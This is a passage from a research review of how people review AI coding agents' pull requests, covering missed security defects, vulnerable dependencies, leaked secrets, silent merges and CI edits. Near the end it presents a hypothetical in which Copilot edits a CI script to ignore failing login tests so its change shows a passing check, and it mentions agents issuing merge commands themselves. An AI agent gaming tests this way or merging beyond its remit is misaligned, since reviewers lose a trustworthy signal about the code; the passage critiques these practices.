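In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) looked for the same pattern in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where a colleague must review every change. From about 405,000 reviews between 2011 and 2019, they collected 516 in which a reviewer had identified a security defect. They also traced defects discovered later back to the changes that caused them, and found 374 reviews in which reviewers had approved those changes.

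| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Poor input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

The researchers gathered the two groups separately, so these figures aren't detection rates, and we can't conclude that reviewers at Chromium OS caught only 8 of every 66 access-control flaws. The contrast between types is more informative. Reviewers mostly caught defects visible in a few lines, such as a call to a function that developers know to avoid, and mostly missed those that become apparent only when the program runs or when the reader understands more of the code.

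The researchers' search method could exaggerate this contrast. They found the successful reviews by searching comments for security terms, which would miss a reviewer who caught an input flaw by writing "what if this is negative?" Missed comments are a less likely explanation for access control, because the search terms included "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate".

By this pattern, the access-control flaw in Dana's login check belongs to a group that reviewers tend to miss.

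Paul and colleagues also fitted a regression to see which factors were associated with reviewers catching a flaw. The strongest factor was the number of directories in the change, and reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change spanned more directories. This could matter for agents, whose security pull requests in 2025 touched 30 files on average. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws in changes meant to fix a bug.

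Longer reviews also caught more defects. But the researchers measured the time until the change was merged or abandoned, which includes waiting, and finding a defect lengthens a review because the author then has to repair it. Braz and colleagues' experiment with the registration page had no such delay, and people who took longer were still more likely to find the password in the log. They weren't significantly more likely to notice the problem with MD5, which requires knowing that it is weak.

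The evidence conflicts on whether more experienced reviewers catch more security flaws. In the holiday experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw, but at Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss one. The busiest Chromium OS reviewers may have received the hardest changes or had less time for each, but the study can't separate these explanations from an effect of experience itself.

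### Does an AI label change what reviewers notice?

Reviewers who distrust agents might read agents' code more carefully and catch more flaws than these experiments suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they require more evidence to approve an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. When some doubt remains, 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

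Experiments have found less difference in what people do. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code in late 2025. For each piece, they randomly varied whether the commit message said the author had used AI and whether the author appeared as a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code's quality, readability or security, or on how many comments reviewers left.

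Participants rated the same code as slightly less secure when it came from a junior engineer. When an agent's code appears under the name of the senior developer who launched it, colleagues may trust it more because of that developer's reputation.

Butler and colleagues' experiment is a limited test of reviewers' scrutiny. The label described a person who had used AI, not an agent working alone, and the researchers couldn't tell how many participants had noticed the label. In the written feedback they checked, only 28 of 238 reviews with the label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 without it.

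Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the paper doesn't report how many of these bugs participants found. Some participants left no comments on code with bugs, so the researchers required at least one comment from everyone who took part later.

Labelling code as AI-generated may still affect how long reviewers look at it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for complex code. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they read the labelled code no more thoroughly.

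The label was highlighted and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so it may have attracted attention for reasons other than distrust. The code in this study also contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to measure whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time improved detection.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest to answering the question. As Rahman and colleagues describe it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision labeled as either human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

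Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment with a different result. Tang and colleagues had 28 students inspect and repair AI-written code, and those who knew an AI had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. However, the students were debugging the code themselves, while a reviewer can approve a change without running it.

### How far the results apply to agents' pull requests

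None of these experiments measured how often people find vulnerabilities in code that an agent wrote. The strongest reason to expect similar results is that reviewers often have to think of an attack before they can notice that nothing prevents it, whoever wrote the code. The label experiments give little reason to think that knowing an agent wrote the code solves this problem.

Agents' code might be harder to review. In a developer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of respondents said that problems in plausible-looking agent code were difficult to spot, and 55% had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. An experiment that gives people one short change and unlimited time does not reproduce the pressure of reviewing that much code.

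The experiments may understate reviewers' ability in other ways. The participants didn't know the project, whereas Tomas knows that his company uses single sign-on, which might prompt him to ask about accounts without passwords. The participants also couldn't ask the author questions, had no colleague checking the same change, and had less at stake than someone responsible for a live website.

The exact rates therefore shouldn't be applied to agents' pull requests. That 21% of volunteers noticed an unchecked quantity doesn't mean Tomas has a 21% chance of noticing the faulty login check. The differences between conditions are more likely to carry over. Reviewers will probably find familiar patterns more often than unfamiliar ones, and find more flaws when thinking about security.

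### What AI reviewers find in changes that people merged

Some flaws that human reviewers missed could have been found before the merge. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 cases from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. In nearly all of them, the change had introduced a vulnerability that nobody reported until after the merge. The researchers gave AI agents the original change and the rest of the project's code, with no hint about the flaw. To get credit, an agent had to explain the flaw's cause, not just locate it.

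The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and all eight missed the same 23. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. A reader might look at the right code and still dismiss the warning because the problem it describes doesn't exist.

The collection contains only flaws that had already got past whatever review the projects did. It leaves out every flaw that people caught, so the AI reviewers' 78% doesn't show that they catch more than people do. The projects are also written in C, C++ and Rust, where many vulnerabilities involve mistakes in handling memory, so the results may not apply to code such as a website's login page.

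An AI reviewer's findings also have to reach the person who decides whether to merge. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they didn't finish sooner.

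## How are risky dependencies and leaked secrets handled?

In pull requests from 2025, agents chose package versions with publicly known vulnerabilities somewhat more often than people did. No study seems to have measured how often reviewers stopped these versions from being added. One team found 74 genuine secrets, such as passwords and keys, leaked in agents' pull requests. People rather than agents had added about two-thirds of them, and only 14 of the 74 received a recorded warning.

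### One line, much unseen code

A *dependency* is a package of other people's code that a program uses. Projects list the packages they use directly in a *manifest*, such as `package.json` in JavaScript. Suppose Dana asks Copilot to let employees download their timesheets as spreadsheets. Copilot decides to use an existing package, here called `sheet-export`, and adds one line to the manifest:

```
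"sheet-export": "2.3.1"
```

This version is *pinned*, so the project gets only release 2.3.1. Copilot could have written a range such as `^2.3.1`, which accepts any later release below 3.0.0. By convention, a change in the first number, called a major upgrade, means that programs using the package may have to change too.

The spreadsheet package has its own dependencies, which can have dependencies too. A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package in this dependency tree, so everyone who builds the project gets the same code. One new line in the manifest can therefore add hundreds of lines to the lockfile.

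The diff shows Tomas the packages' names, version numbers and checksums, but not their code, which the package manager downloads from a public registry. It also doesn't show whether release 2.3.1 has a known vulnerability. To find out, he has to check a database of security advisories or use a tool that does.

### Versions with known vulnerabilities

Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes in AIDev's popular repositories in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*. The changes came from pull requests made between December 2024 and July 2025. The researchers compared each manifest before and after the pull request. They counted a version as vulnerable only if the advisory was already public at the time, so the pull request's author could have found it by checking.

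| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Added or updated dependencies | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a patched version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, repair needs a major upgrade | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Vulnerable dependencies repaired | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version 2.46% of the time (about 1 in 41) and people 1.64% of the time (about 1 in 61). These rates are shares of the second row because the first row includes removals, which don't involve choosing a version.

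The study describes what agents proposed. It doesn't report how many of the 924 vulnerable choices were merged or whether reviewers commented on any of them, so it can't show whether reviewers caught them.

Most of these choices were avoidable, since a patched version existed for about 800 of the 924. But fixing them later can take a lot of work. If the nearest safe release of `sheet-export` is 3.0.0, Tomas can't just ask for a higher version number, because the code Copilot wrote for version 2 may stop working.

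Agents' dependency choices brought in 290 critical vulnerabilities and people's brought in 305, or just under 8 per 1,000 added or updated dependencies in both groups. The agents' extra vulnerabilities were mostly in the lower severity grades. For high-severity vulnerabilities, the grade just below critical, the rates were about 17 per 1,000 for agents and 7 for people.

People also repaired three times as many vulnerable dependencies as they introduced, while agents introduced slightly more than they repaired. Bots may explain some of that difference. Singla and colleagues used AIDev's full human sample, including the pull requests by bots and agents that Duma and colleagues removed. If some of those came from update bots, which replace vulnerable versions, the count of repairs by people is too high.

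Singla and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two rates was statistically significant, because agents and people may have been doing different work. Under a simple test, the gap would be far larger than chance would explain, but that test would assume that every choice is independent. People's pull requests average nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for agents, so a single pull request that sets up a project with old packages can add many vulnerable choices.

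Reading only the manifest causes both false positives and missed vulnerabilities. A version range can resolve to a newer, safe release even when its lowest version is vulnerable, and the paper doesn't explain which version it checked in such cases. Indirect dependencies don't appear in the manifest. Some of the vulnerabilities may also be in functions the project never calls.

### Versions recalled from training data

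Agents may choose old dependency versions because those versions were in the language model's training data. That data ends at some date, so a version number learned from it can be years out of date by the time the model writes a manifest.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested this with much newer agents than those in AIDev. They wrote 60 tasks that each asked for a feature without naming a package, ran each task three times, and compared the versions the agents chose with the latest releases on 2 October 2026. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 used the expected package in 146 runs and declared an out-of-date version in 42 of them (29%). OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used it in 139 runs and declared an out-of-date version in 54 (39%).

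Most of these cases involved GitHub Actions, the reusable components that CI scripts call. Both agents wrote the actions' version labels from memory in all 30 runs, for instance `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

Neither agent declared an out-of-date version of a package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, or PyPI, its Python counterpart. For these registries, the agents mostly ran installation commands that fetch the latest release. The npm result is encouraging because npm accounts for 72% of the dependency changes in Singla and colleagues' study. But only 17 npm runs used the expected package, so the result is compatible with a true rate of out-of-date versions as high as 16%.

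An out-of-date version may have no known vulnerability, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 2.46% from 2025. Some choices of older versions were also deliberate. In one run, DeepSeek found the latest release of a database connector but chose an older one "for predictability".

### How projects treated Dependabot's updates

Maintainers handled automated dependency updates long before coding agents arrived. Dependabot, a GitHub bot, checks a project's dependencies against a database of security advisories and opens a pull request to move a vulnerable package to a patched version. Three studies measured how often projects merged these security updates: *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021), *Securing Dependencies* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues) and *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022).

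| | Dates of the updates | Security updates | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfadel and colleagues | June 2017 to April 2020 | 13,003 | 65% |
| Mohayeji and colleagues | June 2019 to May 2020 | 4,195 | 57% |
| He and colleagues | Up to February 2022 | 37,313 | About 75% |

The highest rate comes from projects that had each merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, so it partly reflects how He and colleagues chose the projects. Siddiq and colleagues found that 65.7% of agents' dependency updates in 2025 were merged, which is within the same range.

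When a Dependabot update went unmerged, it was rarely because developers had rejected it. Alfadel and colleagues read the discussions on updates closed without merging and found that the bot itself had closed most of them. In 51% of cases a newer update had replaced the old one, and in 30% someone had already updated the package by hand. Failed tests accounted for only 3%. In the projects Mohayeji and colleagues studied, 85% of the vulnerabilities were eventually fixed, and developers made over a third of those fixes themselves.

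Maintainers may merge dependency updates without reading them. He et al. surveyed 131 developers and describe a common habit of merging as soon as the tests pass. One respondent wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests". As with Dana's login check, a change can pass every test and still be unsafe.

Passing tests don't confirm that the vulnerability is gone. Mohayeji and colleagues found 133 cases in which a merged security update left a vulnerable version in the project because a bug made Dependabot change only part of the lockfile. They also looked for merged updates that projects later rolled back and found none, which they interpret as a sign that the updates integrate smoothly. The lack of rollbacks may be less reassuring than that, since the 133 cases show that an update can stay in place without removing the vulnerable version.

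Agents' security pull requests wait longer to merge, but the Dependabot data show that this can happen even when no AI wrote the pull request. Dependabot's routine updates took a mean of 1.8 days to merge, while its security updates took 3.5 days in projects that also used routine updates and 8.2 days in projects that didn't. Yet 73% of the surveyed developers said they gave security updates higher priority, and few thought these needed more work to review. He and colleagues suggest that security updates wait longer because developers consider some of the vulnerabilities irrelevant, such as those in tools that never reach the live product.

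This baseline fits agents' dependency changes only loosely. Dependabot takes its version from an advisory and usually changes only the manifest and lockfile, while an agent may add a package while building a new feature. Since April 2026, developers have also been able to assign a Dependabot alert to a coding agent, which opens a draft pull request and tries to fix any tests that the update breaks. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) recommends this for major upgrades that require changes across a project. The reviewer then has to check the rewritten code as well as the version number.

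### Why deleting a password doesn't remove it

A secret is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to something. Suppose Dana wants to test the spreadsheet export on real data, so she adds the database password to a settings file on Copilot's branch and commits the change. An hour later she notices her mistake and deletes the line in a second commit.

The pull request's combined diff no longer shows the password, because the addition and the deletion cancel out. But anyone who can read the repository can still find it in the first commit. Even if Dana erases that commit from the history, a colleague or an automated scraper may already have a copy. Someone could still use the password until she cancels it and issues a new one.

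People often don't revoke leaked secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research by Meli and colleagues, who found that many secrets on public GitHub still worked long after the commit. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in settings files that connect AI agents to outside tools, and 2,117 of those were valid.

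All 14 people interviewed for *Pushed by Accident* (2022) described leaks caused by an ordinary mistake, writing secrets into source code or configuration files. Someone used one participant's leaked secrets to mine cryptocurrency on that participant's systems.

### Secrets in agents' pull requests

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) searched 16,112 file changes in 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev for *security smells*, patterns that suggest a risk without proving a flaw. It covered files where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as CI scripts, server settings, shell scripts and files meant to hold secrets. Two language models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, examined only the added lines, and the study kept every smell that either model reported.

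People also labeled 376 of the file changes. Compared with those labels, the models had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.78, so few of their flags were false alarms, but they missed about a fifth of what people found.

The models flagged 1,563 of the 4,022 pull requests (38.9%), with 8,701 smells in all:

| Category | Smells | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain integrity | 7,160 | A component label that its owner can attach to different code |
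| Excessive privileges | 835 | A program that runs with full control of its container |
| Secrets | 294 | A key written into a file |
| Weak configuration | 163 | Debug mode left on |
| Open network access | 153 | A service that accepts connections from anywhere |
| Unencrypted traffic | 96 | A web address without encryption |

The 38.9% covers only pull requests that changed high-risk files, not all agent pull requests. Supply-chain integrity problems make up 82.3% of the smells, mostly movable labels and installations without a fixed version. An attacker who took over a component with a movable label, such as `actions/checkout@v4`, could attach the label to malicious code, and every project using that label would run the code in its next build. Pinning the component to an exact commit prevents this, but the project then gets no updates to it until someone changes the pinned commit.

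The published results include no comparison with people's pull requests, so they don't show that agents use such labels more than people do.

Secrets account for 99.6% of the smells that the models rated critical, but most of the flagged secrets weren't real. Sakib and colleagues give the counts on a conference poster. Of the 294 flagged secrets, they labelled 272 and judged 74 to be genuine, live credentials (27%). Their two best-known percentages both describe these 74:

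- **Who added them.** People had added 50 (67.6%) and agents 24 (32.4%).
- **Who noticed.** Reviewers and security tools left no warning about 60 (81.1%) and reported 14.

With so few cases, sampling error alone means the people's share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 77%, and the share without a warning from 71% to 88%. The ranges would be wider if several secrets came from the same pull request.

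Sakib and colleagues conclude that human and automated review failed to detect 81.1% of the genuine secrets before integration. However, a chart on their poster labels those 60 secrets "silently removed", without explaining the label. Anyone who deleted a secret without commenting, as in Dana's second commit, had probably noticed it. It is therefore safer to read the 81.1% as the share of secrets that drew no recorded warning. Silent deletion would still be a poor outcome if nobody cancelled the credential, and the published counts don't show whether anyone did.

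The poster attributes all 14 warnings to automated tools. Four came from Qodo, an AI code reviewer, three from GitHub's security scanner, three from Copilot, and one each from four other tools. Some people may have raised the matter privately instead, which would be sensible when a public comment could point attackers to a working key.

### Whose changes need checking?

Kraishan also found possible secrets more often in people's pull requests than in agents'. A pattern for hardcoded credentials matched 2.2% of the 1,225 analysed pull requests by people (about 27) and 0.9% of the 7,708 by agents (about 69). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

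The rate also differed between agents. It was 0.5% for Codex and Cursor but 3.3% for Claude Code, above the rate for people. Claude Code's figure represents only about eight pull requests and may again be higher because its changes are longer.

Nobody checked whether Kraishan's matches were real secrets, and people may write more made-up passwords for tests than agents do. If 27% of the matches were real, the share Sakib and colleagues found among the secrets they labelled, about 19 agent pull requests and 7 human ones would contain a real secret, too few for a firm comparison.

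The two studies also assign responsibility differently. Kraishan compares pull requests opened by agents with those opened by people, so the password that Dana adds to Copilot's branch counts against the agent. Sakib and colleagues would attribute it to Dana, because they look inside agents' pull requests and identify who added each secret. Some of Kraishan's 0.9% may therefore be people's mistakes. Sakib and colleagues may attribute some secrets written by agents to developers, because some agents work through a developer's account.

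Neither study shows that a typical developer is more careless than an agent. A fair comparison would require knowing how many lines or commits each contributed to the same pull requests. People also handle real credentials more often, while an agent in a temporary environment may have no production password to leak unless a developer gives it one.

Still, the label "agent pull request" is a poor guide to where a reviewer should look for secrets, because such a pull request can also contain commits by the developer who launched the agent, often made by hand to get something working. A reviewer who checked only the agent-signed commits in Sakib and colleagues' collection would have skipped 50 of the 74 genuine secrets. Automated secret scanning can check every commit, whoever made it. For dependencies, the 2025 evidence gives more reason to check the agent's own choices, including any package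 it added while working on something else.

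## How often do sensitive changes merge without discussion?

In June and July 2025, about half of the agent pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files ended as silent merges, in which no person other than the author left a comment or formal review. The rate was 43% in one dataset and 56% in another, compared with 19% for similar pull requests by people. These figures come from Soualhi and Suleiman's study of 26,999 merged pull requests and cover only one kind of sensitive change. Nobody seems to have published silent-merge rates for changes to login checks, secrets or input validation.

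### One agent produced most of the silence

Soualhi and Suleiman took 21,855 of their pull requests, all by agents, from a later release of AIDev. The other 5,144, of which 2,570 were by agents and 2,574 by people, came from a separate collection called MOSAIC-3M. All the pull requests were merged by the end of August 2025 and came from repositories with more than 100 stars.

Across all kinds of change, 79.3% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev and 49.0% of those in MOSAIC-3M merged silently. The researchers first excluded comments by bots and by the pull request's own author. Excluding the author's comments changed the result for only about 3% of pull requests, so in most silent merges the account that opened the pull request hadn't commented either.

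Codex accounts for 90.2% of the silent merges in AIDev. Together with the published totals, that implies that about 92% of Codex's merged pull requests were silent, compared with about 35% of the other agents'. Codex wrote 77% of the AIDev pull requests in the study but 11% of the agents' pull requests in MOSAIC-3M, which probably explains much of the gap between the silent-merge rates of 79.3% in AIDev and 49.0% in MOSAIC-3M.

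### How the study paired pull requests

To find out whether deployment files change how people review, Soualhi and Suleiman needed pull requests that were alike in other ways. They used the file-path rules described earlier to label a pull request "dual-scope", or mixed, if it changed at least one application file and one deployment file. In AIDev, 979 pull requests (4.5%) were mixed, and 77% of those changed a CI file.

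The researchers then paired each mixed pull request with a similar one that came from the same agent but didn't change deployment files. They started with the mixed pull requests that changed the most application files, since these are the hardest to match, and used each partner only once. They left a mixed pull request unmatched if its closest candidate differed by more than 0.28 standard deviations in the number of application files changed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

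Suppose a Copilot pull request changes four Python files in a website's backend, adds a test and edits the CI script. Its partner would be another Copilot pull request that changes about four backend files in a Python project and includes a test, but doesn't change deployment.

Matching produced 687 pairs in AIDev. The other 292 mixed pull requests were mostly too large to match, so the results don't cover the biggest changes. They also exclude pull requests that changed deployment files but no application code (for example, a single CI script), which were about as common as the mixed ones.

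### Did deployment files attract more review?

In MOSAIC-3M, the researchers matched people's pull requests in the same way, apart from the agent. These are the silent-merge rates for all three sets of pairs:

| | Pairs | Application code only | With deployment files | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% | 0.015 |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% | 0.052 |
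| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% | 0.84 |

Both AIDev rates are far below the overall 79.3% because Codex wrote only a third of the mixed pull requests, and each partner comes from the same agent as the mixed pull request it is paired with.

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only pairs in which the two pull requests had different outcomes. The published results imply 124 such pairs in AIDev. The application-only pull request was the one that merged silently in 76 of these pairs, and the mixed one was in the other 48. Pull requests with deployment files therefore got slightly more review, but the net difference is only 28 pairs out of 687.

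In MOSAIC-3M, the outcomes differed in 27 pairs, and in 19 of them the mixed pull request was the one merged without discussion. If three of those 19 had gone the other way, the split would have been 16 to 11, which could easily be chance. The seemingly large increase from 42.5% to 56.2% therefore depends on very few cases.

Even so, the results from the two datasets differ by more than chance would easily explain. Both datasets cover the same two months, so the difference probably comes from the agents or the repositories. Claude Code wrote 55 of the 117 mixed agent pull requests in MOSAIC-3M, while AIDev is missing the file lists for nearly all of Claude Code's work. This explanation remains a guess because the paper doesn't include silent-merge rates for each agent's pairs.

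Soualhi and Suleiman conclude that people review each other's deployment changes consistently but agents' erratically. The rate of silent merges barely changed for people, but a rough test of whether the agents' shift in MOSAIC-3M differs from the people's gives a p-value of about 0.08, so this contrast is uncertain too. It is clearer that agents' application-only pull requests merged silently more often than people's, at about twice the rate. However, the researchers matched agents with agents and people with people, so the two groups may have worked in different projects.

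The amount of review also varied with the type of deployment file. In AIDev, mixed pull requests averaged 3.1 rounds of review by others if they changed automation scripts, such as shell scripts, and 2.2 if they changed CI files. The averages in MOSAIC-3M were 3.4 and 0.9, though the script average came from a dozen or fewer pull requests. The lower averages for CI files may be surprising, since these files determine which tests run.

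### Half an hour or two days

Mixed pull requests that merged silently took a median of 26 minutes to merge in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. Those that people reviewed took a median of 49.8 hours in AIDev and 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

The long times include waiting as well as reading. Reviewers may also comment mainly on changes that have a problem, and those changes would have taken longer even without comments.

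The short times also don't prove that nobody read the code. The median mixed pull request in the AIDev pairs changed six application files and one deployment file, and a developer who knows the project could read a small change of that kind in 26 minutes. But the automated tests also have to run in that time, and half of the silent merges took less than 26 minutes.

### Outside contributors

Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at 2,232 merged pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from accounts with no formal role in the project, to exclude owners who might be merging their own work without asking anyone. Other people had reviewed 82.7% of the pull requests by humans and 63.6% of those by agents, a difference of 19 percentage points.

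The paper's abstract expresses this difference as 63.7% lower odds of review, which sounds much larger. Before any adjustment, the odds work out as follows:

```
people:  0.827 / 0.173 = 4.78
agents:  0.636 / 0.364 = 1.75
ratio:   1.75 / 4.78   = 0.37
```

After adjustment for the size of the change, the inclusion of tests and the project's popularity, the odds ratio is 0.363, so the odds of human review are "63.7% lower". The review rate itself fell by less. People reviewed 64% of the agents' pull requests, whereas a 63.7% fall in the rate would have left only about 30% reviewed.

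This comparison covers all changes by outside contributors, including documentation fixes. Soualhi and Suleiman don't report it for deployment files alone. Their abstract follows it with "Consequently" and the silent-merge rates for mixed pull requests, but neither figure follows from the other.

These agents were also probably not all working for outsiders. Copilot's and Devin's own accounts may have no formal role in a project even when its owner requested the work. The review rate for all outside contributors was 71.4%. If that figure covers the same 2,232 pull requests, agents wrote about 1,320 of them. Copilot and Devin contributed 1,363 pull requests to the dataset, so they could account for most of the "outside" agent pull requests. If so, the study compares strangers' contributions with work that maintainers had requested.

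Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, avoid this problem by separating pull requests that agents opened from bot accounts. They used AIDev's popular repositories and collected people's pull requests from the same projects and period. They then checked who had written the existing code when the project received its first agent pull request. These are the shares of merged pull requests with no comment or review from anyone except the author and bots, calculated from their counts:

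| Opened by | With an agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the top half by code owned | 60.7% | 14.7% |
| Developers in the bottom half | 57.5% | 23.0% |
| Developers who owned no code in the project | 86.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot accounts | 1.7% | not applicable |

Developers who owned no code and used an agent had by far the highest rate. These developers were not necessarily outsiders. Someone who starts a new project with an agent owns none of its code at first, and Gao and colleagues did not link usernames belonging to the same person.

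The repository mochilang/mochi may also distort the top rate. It has 8,913 pull requests, more than the two groups of code owners have combined, so many of them probably belong to developers who owned no code. Even if all 8,913 were in that group and had merged silently, at least 62% of the group's other merges would still have been silent, so this repository alone does not explain the gap between agents and people in this table.

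The 1.7% for bot accounts is harder to believe, because Soualhi and Suleiman's totals imply that at least 30% of Copilot's and Devin's pull requests in MOSAIC-3M merged silently. Gao and colleagues may have counted some automated comments as human, since their bot detection can miss accounts with little activity. A developer who comments on a pull request that Copilot opened for them also counts as someone other than the author.

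A third comparison found almost no gap in review rates. By Duma and colleagues' counts, at least one person had reviewed 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's in repositories that appear in both AIDev's agent and human samples. Across all of AIDev's popular repositories, the figure for agents was only 15.9%. These figures include pull requests that never merged and count instructions to an agent as review. The comparison still suggests that much of the apparent neglect of agents' work comes from projects where people review few pull requests, regardless of who wrote them.

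### When a pull request changes its own tests

A maintainer who merges without comment may be relying on CI. That is risky when the pull request changes the CI script, because GitHub normally tests the pull request with the changed script.

Suppose Copilot is adding the timesheet export to Dana's website. The project's login tests keep failing in CI because they need a service that isn't available there. The script contains this step:

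```
- name: Run tests
  run: pytest tests/
```

To get the export through, Copilot changes it to:

```
- name: Run tests
  run: pytest tests/ --ignore=tests/test_login.py
```

The remaining tests pass, so Tomas sees the usual green tick even though the login tests didn't run. After the merge, CI skips the login tests on every later pull request too. Even if someone wrote a test that could catch the faulty login check, CI would not run it.

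Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification and argue that a passed check then gives "zero independent assurance" that the build is sound. This is true of an edit like Copilot's, where a pass gives no information about the login code, but it is too strong as a general rule. A project may have several CI scripts, and those the pull request didn't change still provide an independent check. Many edits to CI files are also unrelated to tests, such as a change to how the project publishes a release. The researchers did not count how many of the edits removed or weakened a test, and 23% of the mixed pull requests in AIDev changed no CI file.

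The same problem limits what build results can show about agents' CI changes. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, analysed 99,930 CI runs on agents' pull requests from AIDev. Runs succeeded 75.6% of the time when the pull request changed a GitHub CI file and 74.9% when it did not. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. The result suggests that agents seldom break CI outright. But a run also succeeds if a script skips the failing tests, so the success rate can't distinguish a good change from one that hides a fault.

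Projects merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed CI files, slightly less than the 71.8% they merged of the rest. But they were not wary of CI changes from every agent. They merged Copilot's and Devin's CI changes more often than those agents' other pull requests, and Codex's less often.

Changes to the tests themselves can have the same effect as changes to the script, and people may review them even less. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, in projects that merge some pull requests without review, 69% of the agents' test changes had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The study suggests that projects choose what to review based on how risky it seems. Deleting or loosening an existing test can let a flaw through later, even though adding a new one looks harmless.

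An attacker could also use a CI script to run their own code on the project's build machines, where it might find passwords or signing keys. This is called poisoned pipeline execution. The code runs when the tests start, so a review just before the merge could come too late. The default wait before CI runs on Copilot's pull requests gives someone a chance to review the changes first.

### Does a silent merge bypass review?

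Soualhi and Suleiman call the silent merges a "structural bypass" of maintainers' control. The term suggests that changes get into a project without passing anyone who could have stopped them, which a GitHub record with no comments doesn't establish.

Only someone with write permission, or a tool that such a person has authorised, can merge a pull request. If a real outsider's change merges without discussion, a maintainer has probably looked at it at least briefly. This isn't certain, because *Who Approved This?* (2026) documents agents issuing merge commands themselves at a fintech startup.

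The person who merges a change is often the one who asked for it. Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters had merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of the human ones. For its analysis of CI results, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) selected 6,337 agent pull requests that were each merged by the developer who had assigned the task.

A pull request merged without discussion on GitHub may still have been reviewed. A developer running Claude Code in her terminal can read each edit as the agent makes it, ask for corrections there, and open a pull request only to run the tests. She might also show the change to a colleague on a video call, or she might read nothing. GitHub's record looks the same in each case, and Soualhi and Suleiman acknowledge that they can't observe private conversations.

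The same merge can therefore count as reviewed in one study and silent in another. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that in 78.9% of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, a single developer reviewed the agent's work, made any needed fixes and merged it. The underlying study, Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou's *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), defines this pattern as one person both reviewing and committing code. Soualhi and Suleiman would count many such merges as silent, because that person may also be the pull request's author.

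Dana's own reading is still not an independent check, since she wants her task finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it. The silent-merge rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how often a visible second opinion was missing, but a poor guide to how often changes went unread.

The study also includes only merged pull requests. If reviewers reject many of the agent changes they examine, leaving out those reviews makes agents' pull requests look more silent than they are. Gao and colleagues' counts show that this effect is small in AIDev as a whole. Among pull requests that developers opened with an agent, 79.0% of the merged ones were silent, compared with 75.4% of all closed ones. Nobody has published the same comparison for deployment files, where reviewers might reject more changes.

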